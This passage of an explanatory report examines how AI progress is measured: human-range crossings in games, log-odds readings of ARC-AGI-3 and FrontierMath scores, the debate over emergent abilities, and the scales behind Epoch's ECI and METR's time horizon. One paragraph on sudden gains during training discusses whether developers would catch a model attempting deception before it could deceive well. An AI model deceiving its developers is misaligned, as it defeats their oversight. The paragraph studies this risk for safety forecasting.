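| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Several of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) could not trace the source of the 800-point rating for a program in 1957. It uses 2006 as the end date because a program's rating first passed the highest human rating that year. If the end date is instead Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the crossing took 40 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers beginner-level play partly from a television demonstration and its effect on IBM's share price.

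*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts DeepMind's victory over a strong professional in this fast-moving war game as "high professional" level, which is not clearly superhuman. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet partly because of how AI Impacts defined that range. The "beginners" were five people who tried the task and got a median of 81% right, and the top human level was one person who had practised and got 94.9% right. Almost nobody labels pictures competitively, but if millions of people had spent years training for it, the best would probably be better and the crossing would have taken longer. Atari games are evidence against this explanation, since Brundage found that AI was near human level at them only briefly, around 2014 and 2015.

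AI can take decades to cross the human performance range on a task and still move through part of it quickly. Go programs took nearly three decades to go from beginner to strong amateur, then covered the whole professional range in about two years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the AlphaGo that had beaten him.

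### ARC-AGI-3 and log-odds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles, a bit like video games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI score when the test was released was 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation then reported 30.16% for an Anthropic model on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for an OpenAI model on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

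The size of each gain depends on the scale. Going from 0.5% to 1% doubles the score, while going from 50% to 50.5% barely changes it. One common way to allow for this is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

| Date | Best score | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | | −5.29 | |
| 24 July | 30.16% | 29.7 | −0.84 | 4.45 |
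| 3 September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 0.52 | 1.36 |

Elo ratings treat the chance of winning in much the same way, since every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

September's gain is larger in percentage points, but July's is more than three times as large in log-odds. July's gain took about four months and September's took 41 days, so progress sped up from about 7 percentage points a month to about 24, but stayed at roughly 1 a month in log-odds. Compared with the trend from March to July, the September score was about three months early in percentage points and on schedule in log-odds.

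Log-odds aren't automatically the right scale, because equal steps represent equal gains in ability only under certain assumptions about how the difficulty of the puzzles varies. Log-odds are also very sensitive to small changes in scores near 0% and 100%. The original March version of the paper gave a best score of 0.37% instead of 0.50%, and that difference is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 57.5%. In any case, three points are hardly enough to establish a trend that could be broken.

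A model's score also depends on the software around it, called the harness. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same setup and which the foundation uses for comparisons. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The difference between the two scores is 6.4 in log-odds, more than the entire rise since March. A chart comparing 0.50% with 99.9% would therefore show a jump that came largely from changing the harness.

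Test designers also look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so scores on a new test of this kind start near zero even if AI is improving steadily. Suppose a model starts at 0.5% and gains 1 unit of log-odds every month. It will score about 4% after two months, 22% after four, 67% after six and 94% after eight. Most people would see a sudden surge after the fourth month, although the monthly gain in log-odds stayed the same.

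### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

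Those scores come from different problem sets. The original tier had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), has 43. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model gets no credit for solving it correctly, so the early scores were probably too low.

This can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved two or three would still have solved only about 7% to 10% of the remaining 29. But the two scores are 14 months apart, so they can't show whether progress was steady or came in a jump. The comparison also doesn't hold compute fixed, so greater spending may account for some of the gain, as it did for AlphaGo.

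Tier 4 also can't measure much more progress. Each of its 43 problems is worth 2.3 percentage points. A model that solves them all has infinite log-odds, and a much better model would get the same score.

### From scores to practical use

AlphaFold 2's predictions were useful almost immediately. Lupas and colleagues had spent nearly a decade trying to work out the structure of one protein from X-ray data, but needed a good approximate model to start from. AlphaFold 2's prediction, which scored about 80, let them solve the structure easily. The next-best predictions scored about 55 and were poor starting points. The threshold for usefulness on this task was somewhere between 55 and 80, so predictions could have become useful quite suddenly even if scores had risen smoothly through that range.

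The contest may understate how well such programs do in ordinary use. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that most recently solved protein structures are easier to predict than those in the contest.

However, the score covers only part of what biologists want to know. AlphaFold 2 predicted a fixed shape, but Lupas and colleagues also wanted to know how a protein folds, how it moves and what it binds to. Its success also didn't extend to every similar problem. In the 2024 contest, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that deep learning was still no better than older methods at predicting the shapes of RNA molecules, and both did very badly without a related structure to copy from. They think the main reason is that scientists have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the programs have much less to learn from.

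## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Some of the best-known evidence for sudden progress comes from experiments that don't measure progress over calendar time. Researchers train several versions of a language model, a program that predicts text, and plot each version's score on a task against its size or training compute. Or they test one model repeatedly during training and plot its score against the amount of training. If the curve stays flat and then rises sharply, the ability appeared suddenly as the models grew or as training went on. Whether people would also experience a sudden change over time depends on when developers train larger models and how much larger they make them.

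### Scaling laws

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Scaling laws describe how the average loss falls as models grow. With a fixed amount of training data, one common form is L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain at any model size, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α is 0.1, making a model ten times larger reduces its loss above L∞ by about 21%, whatever its original size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span a more than ten-million-fold range of scale. But because this loss is an average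 over all kinds of text, it can fall smoothly even when a particular ability does not improve smoothly.

### The list of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance. They mostly collected results that other groups had already published. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add three-digit numbers. They also counted methods as emergent if they help only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved results only at around 100 billion parameters.

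Their largest source was BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many researchers contributed. Two members of the group sorted 210 of its tasks by how scores changed with model size, and counting the tasks on their lists gives these totals:

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 |
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| No model did better than chance | 45 |
| Something else, such as very noisy scores | 40 |

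They used no fixed rule for what counted as "near chance", so another pair of researchers might have produced somewhat different totals.

A bigger problem is that the models were far apart in size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, three families of models rose above chance only at their largest version. These are the last steps in each family:

| Family | Second-largest version (parameters) | Largest version (parameters) | Increase in training compute |
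|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14-fold |
| Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |

With no model in between, a gradual climb across a 66-fold range of compute looks the same as a cliff.

The size at which an ability appears also isn't fixed. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, had not, though both were more than twice as large and were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, including more code and more text in other languages.

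### How a metric can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, its accuracy is p¹⁰:

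| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Improving the model from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to accuracy, while the smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is inaccurate, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

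Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and so will seem to lack the ability completely.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect without long answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26% gets no credit, but a slightly larger model that gives them 26% and 24% gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale and a task counts as solved once that score passes a threshold. On a test with many questions of varying difficulty, the overall score should rise more gradually because each question has its own threshold, but models will start to solve questions of similar difficulty at about the same size.

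Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation in three ways. They first gave four sizes of GPT-3 problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On problems with longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models grew. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

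Schaeffer et al. (2023) also examined BIG-Bench. The emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand appeared on only four of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of those metrics accounted for more than 92% of them. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for choosing the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options, the jumps disappeared.

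"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created jumps on purpose in small image-processing networks. As the networks grew, the error in their reconstructed images fell smoothly. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

This is strong evidence that a metric can create a jump, and that it did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, since it would mean little if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics anyway. The group's automatic test for jumps also ignores how much larger each model was than the last. It divides the total change in score by the typical change between one model and the next, so a change counts the same whether compute grew 66-fold or only doubled.

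Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still at chance. But when they scored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, the jumps remained. This result is only weak evidence against the criticism because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, two widely used partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, change sharply when a model makes slightly fewer mistakes.

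A smoother metric isn't always a better one. A ten-digit bank account number with nine correct digits is useless, so someone who depends on the model to copy such numbers really will see it go from useless to useful over a fairly small range of p. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. They claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities.

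### Thresholds that remain under smoother metrics

One reply to the metric argument is that some tasks are impossible for a small enough model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the stages of calculation that text passes through. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the "mirage" claim. It shows that no metric could find the full ability in a model with too few layers. But layers can only be added in whole numbers, and we can't infer from a minimum size how quickly performance improves above it.

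Better evidence comes from plotting ability against loss instead of size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

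On eight of the twelve sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematics word problems in both English and Chinese. The threshold was the same even though the exams are multiple-choice and the word problems require a written answer.

Du and colleagues also scored the two exams with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. Their analysis casts doubt on the Brier score as evidence of smooth progress. Lower Brier scores are better, and on a question with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 0.75 if it gives each option 25%, but averages 1.5 if it always gives one option 100%. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. In their experiments, the Brier score improved before the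 threshold but was still no better than 0.75. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could have the same cause.

Scores start to improve at the threshold and then climb gradually, which is more like an acceleration than a jump. The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. But *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found the same pattern in small models. With one exception, models of different sizes gained the ability to recall earlier sequences at nearly the same loss, although the larger ones needed fewer training examples to get there.

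It is less clear what the models learn at the threshold. One explanation for the jump on MMLU is that models already know some of the answers but suddenly learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. But Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose smoothly from the start. They suspect that MMLU is harder than RACE. The word problems also support this view, because they aren't multiple-choice.

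### Sudden changes during training

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues observed in networks trained on small sets of algorithmic problems. A network first memorised its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, its performance on new examples rose to perfect. Du and colleagues caution that large language models usually aren't trained enough to memorise all their training text. But the models may learn some patterns in it thoroughly, such as addition, while predicting the rest badly.

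If the choice of metric causes a jump, other measures of the same model should change smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, changed abruptly together. This is hard to explain by one badly chosen metric.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They used Pythia, a set of small language models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training. They had ten models at each of five sizes, all started from different random parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but every model at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it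 earlier on average. In the training run they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so a threshold in the scoring can't explain the jump.

The leap happened when the model learned which earlier tokens to use. A language model has many components called attention heads, each of which determines how much the model uses each earlier token. Before the leap, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly, but afterwards they focused on the tokens that mattered for the task. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the previous checkpoint, that checkpoint could do most of what the later one could.

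The researchers also built an artificial task that shows why learning of this kind can be all-or-nothing. Each input is a row of 16 random bits, and each output bit depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. A model that has found only two of the three bits can't predict the output better than by guessing, so loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model found another set of three. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

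This result is a problem for Kulveit's argument that developers who test a model throughout training would see it attempt deception badly before it could deceive well. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. In a three-month run, the same gap would be about 15 hours, which leaves little time to notice a half-formed ability. But continuing a number sequence is far simpler than deceiving someone, and the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters. A complicated ability probably needs many such patterns, which a model would learn at different times.

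Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues that text prediction consists of many separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. This would explain how the average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills improve suddenly. If there are thousands of skills and models learn them at different times, no single one has much effect on the average.

### Luck between training runs

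Training starts from random parameters, and researchers usually train only one model at each size because large models are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of models at each size. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high.

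This can produce a sudden jump on a chart. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing every model fail up to some size and every larger model succeed. That looks like a sharp threshold, but repeating the experiment would often put it at a different size.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. So they disagree with both sides of the earlier debate. They think the jumps are real, because each model either has the skill or doesn't, but the size at which a jump appears is partly luck. They did find a minimum size for addition. No single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, and successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, though most models of that size still failed.

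In an experiment closer to normal practice, the researchers then reset the last part of two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and retrained each one 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 copies of the model with 500 million parameters split into two groups. Some scored close to 0% on MMLU because they didn't give their answers in the required form, and the rest scored around chance (25%) or better. All 80 copies of the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better.

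This experiment mostly tested whether a damaged model could relearn how to answer multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show that two full training runs of a frontier model would differ as much, and few could afford to test that. But it is a good reason not to conclude much from a jump that appears in results from only one model of each size.

### Abrupt or unpredicted?

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that people use "emergent" for two separate properties, sharpness and unpredictability. A change can have either one alone. Suppose the loss per token on a ten-token task halves with each tenfold increase in compute:

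| Training compute | Loss per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 58% |

A forecaster who has seen only the first two models and assumes accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase will predict less than 4% accuracy for the fourth. One who instead extrapolates the loss and then converts it into accuracy will predict 33%, and so will expect the steep rise that surprises the first forecaster.

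The threshold that Du and colleagues found is harder to foresee. Suppose the loss can never fall below 1.7, α is 0.1, and the largest model so far has a loss of 2.3. The scaling law predicts that a model with about six times as many parameters will reach 2.2. But nobody would know that 2.2 matters until some model had passed it. Failures by smaller models can also mislead people about why the models fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

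Gradual changes can still surprise people. Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on a counting task fell as models grew over part of the size range, because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving.

Developers can get advance notice of an ability by training a smaller model directly on the task. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues tried this and found that some abilities appeared at smaller sizes. The smaller models were probably already large enough to learn these abilities but had seen too few examples. This method could warn developers only about abilities they already suspect, because they have to choose the task first.

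Forecasts of particular abilities are still much worse than forecasts of loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for task performance as substantially noisier and less reliable. One reason is that developers train models further after the main run, for example to follow instructions. This can change scores a lot, and a forecast based only on the main run's compute will miss the change.

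### From scale to the calendar

If compute grows steadily and developers release models often, an ability that jumps when plotted against compute will rise gradually when plotted against time. At the tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI estimated for the years up to AlphaGo Zero, compute would take about 14 months to grow 14-fold, the gap between the two largest versions of GPT-3, and about 22 months to grow 66-fold, the gap in Chinchilla. If developers had released a model every month, people might have seen MMLU scores rise over a year or more.

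An ability is more likely to jump suddenly from one release to the next if the developer greatly increases compute between them. Suppose an ability improves smoothly over a tenfold range of compute. If each new model uses twice as much compute as the last, three or four releases will fall within that range. If one model uses 20 times as much as the one before it, the whole improvement can arrive in a single release.

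A jump in overall ability would also require models to cross the thresholds for many tasks at once. Suppose a model either passes or fails each of 100 tasks. If the thresholds are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute and compute grows tenfold a year, models will pass about three more tasks each month, and the average score will rise steadily. If 60 of the tasks share a threshold, the average will jump by 60 points when a model first crosses it.

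Some evidence suggests that tasks do share thresholds. Of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues called emergent, 42 (a fifth of all the tasks they sorted) first rose above chance in the PaLM family. This may be because the tasks rely on the same general skill. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. If a model suddenly got better at learning from examples, its scores on many tests could rise together. The same would happen if it learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, but it would then have improved much less than the scores suggest.

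However, PaLM's gains didn't all come from scale, since its 62-billion-parameter version had already passed 14 of those 42 tasks with less compute than GPT-3. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on the four sets of questions that shared a threshold rose gradually once the models had passed it, so the average score over all twelve sets would have curved upwards rather than jumped.

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the past rate. If every earlier model scored at chance on one of these tasks, that rate is zero and the size can't be calculated. As with the Xootr scooter, getting a meaningful number of years would require a broader metric that was already rising.

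## How general AI capability is put on a scale

A single benchmark can show progress only while models' scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and that period rarely lasts more than a few years. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 92% on a set of school word problems but 1% on a mock contest for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 87% on the mock contest and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

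The two most widely used ways around this are the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR bases on how long people take to do each task.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for exams that estimate the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. Here the models take the test, and each benchmark counts as one question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula:

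score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The larger the slope α, the narrower the range of capability over which scores climb from near 0% to near 100%.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, but they can be worked out if enough models have taken the same benchmarks. Here is a small made-up case:

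| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 73% | 2 |
| Model 3 | Not tested | 88% | 2.5 |

Setting D = 0 and α = 1 for the easy benchmark fixes the scale. The first two models scored 73% and 88% on it, which are log-odds of about 1 and 2, so their capabilities are about 1 and 2. On the hard benchmark, the same models have log-odds of −1 and 1. One unit of capability therefore adds 2 to the log-odds, so α is 2. A model with a capability halfway between theirs would score 50%, so D is 1.5. Model 3 was not tested on the easy benchmark, but its 88% on the hard one puts its capability at 2.5, so it should get about 92% on the easy one. If no model had been tested on both benchmarks, there would be no way to compare them.

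Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs. Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so they used the values that minimized the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

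GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero and the unit size are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius, so it is meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. In Epoch AI's data, one version of Claude Opus 4.1 and one version of OpenAI's o3-mini both have an ECI of 138.6, but the Claude model scored 40% on the mock mathematics contest and o3-mini scored 64%. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to score higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than it predicted on one that uses images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

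### METR's time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure and reanalyses its data. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Software engineers usually make about four timed attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

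AI models then try each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. How long the model takes doesn't matter. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are constants that the fit determines. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds by b. If b is about 0.69, each doubling halves the odds, and a model's results might look like this:

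| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

A model's 50% horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The whole curve was pulled down because the model failed every task between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

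Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If everyone in the sample took twice as long as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would be the same. If slower people had done the long tasks and faster people the short ones, the error would increase with task length, and the growth rate would be wrong too.

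METR's measure also has an upper limit. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks that it usually fails, and the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A model far better than Mythos might be hard to distinguish from one slightly better, so a jump above that level could easily go unmeasured.

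### Are the units equal?

Comparing the sizes of two advances requires an interval scale, on which a unit is the same amount everywhere. The Celsius temperature scale is one example. Converting to Fahrenheit changes the numbers, but a rise twice as large as another is still twice as large.

AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity depends on the scale used. Multiplying every value by 1.8 and adding 32 doesn't change the number of years, but taking logarithms can reduce it from 95 to 9.5, as in the earlier example.

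In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, Gregory Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. He writes that the size of a gain on the ECI depends on the link function, the curve that connects capability to scores. With the logistic curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as much capability as going from 50% to 60%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains are equal. Lewis cites Ho and colleagues' own comparison, in which the data barely distinguished the two, with the logistic curve accounting for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%.

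Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the broad trend. He is more concerned that the ECI assumes the same curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching it. Scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks would all have to relate to general capability in the same way, and there isn't much reason to expect that. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

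There is a simpler way to see the problem. Replace C with K = e^C and D with M = e^D. The ECI's formula then becomes

score = K^α ÷ (K^α + M^α)

The versions using C and K predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one over the other. But if C goes up by the same amount each year, K grows exponentially.

Chess ratings have the same ambiguity, but it causes less trouble because a 100-point lead always means the same odds of winning, and winning is most of what people mean by being good at chess. An AI index could come close to this if all its benchmarks had the same slope, because one unit of capability would then add the same amount to the log-odds on each of them. Lewis replies that this would be a proper scale for answering benchmark questions, which is different from doing mathematics or software engineering. If one person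 scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

### Benchmarks made to fit the models

Benchmark designers want their benchmarks to distinguish between models that exist now or will exist soon. This could hide a change in the pace of progress. If models started improving more slowly, designers might write questions in a narrower range of difficulty so that the newest models still got different scores. Scores would then keep rising at the old rate. The slope α is supposed to correct for this, but the correction works only if the benchmarks share the same curve.

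*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier post on the same forum, gives a similar warning about single benchmarks. FrontierMath then had 300 problems. If a model suddenly solves 60 more, its score rises by 20 percentage points, whether it has become much better at mathematics or has learned one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need.

Lewis found some evidence that benchmarks have changed in this way. Those released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. The newer benchmarks also concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. Reasoning models do best on these, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 might have come from this change in what benchmarks test.

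He calls this far from conclusive. Older benchmarks might have shallow slopes simply because most of the models Epoch AI has tested are recent and score near the top of those benchmarks. In the discussion below his essay, he guessed that the acceleration would shrink only slightly if someone recalculated the index with benchmarks older than the models.

The time horizon may have a similar problem where two sets of tasks meet. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks come mostly from a separate set of very short ones, and Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, the curve would bend upwards as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones, even at a constant rate of progress. The ECI and the time horizon would then share a distortion, and their agreement about 2024 would be weaker evidence than it looks. According to *The length of horizons*, METR's researchers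 removed the short tasks, used the results from 2023 to 2025 to estimate the trend since 2019, and found that the estimate agreed with the overall trend. This suggests that the short tasks aren't responsible for the long-run trend, but it doesn't rule out a bend in the middle.

### One picture on two axes

On the usual charts, the ECI looks like a fairly straight line and the time horizon like an explosion. Ho and colleagues found that the two are closely related. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. With the horizon in minutes, the relationship is roughly

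time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Applying it to four well-known models gives these figures:

| Model | Capability | Gain | Implied time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 minutes | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The steps in capability are nearly equal, and the steps in time horizon would also look nearly equal on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the last step in time horizon is about twelve times as large as the first.

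Suppose these models had come out exactly a year apart, though the real intervals were irregular. A straight line through the first three capabilities rises by 0.34 a year, which would put GPT-5 about a month ahead of trend. A straight line from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 46 rises by 21 minutes a year, which would put GPT-5 more than five years ahead. AI Impacts would probably have fitted an exponential to the minutes, which gives the same answer as the capabilities, but doing so means treating equal ratios of time as equal amounts of progress.

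Lewis argues for the logarithm because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He expects to answer questions from the multiplication table much faster than a child who hasn't memorised it yet. But on an exam question for doctoral students in mathematics, he expects to take vastly longer than one of those students, perhaps weeks with the textbooks. METR found that its own staff were about ten times as fast as the engineers it hired on tasks from maintaining METR's code, and few people would call them ten times as capable. If human times behave like this, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon because of how human working times grow, not because of how AI improves.

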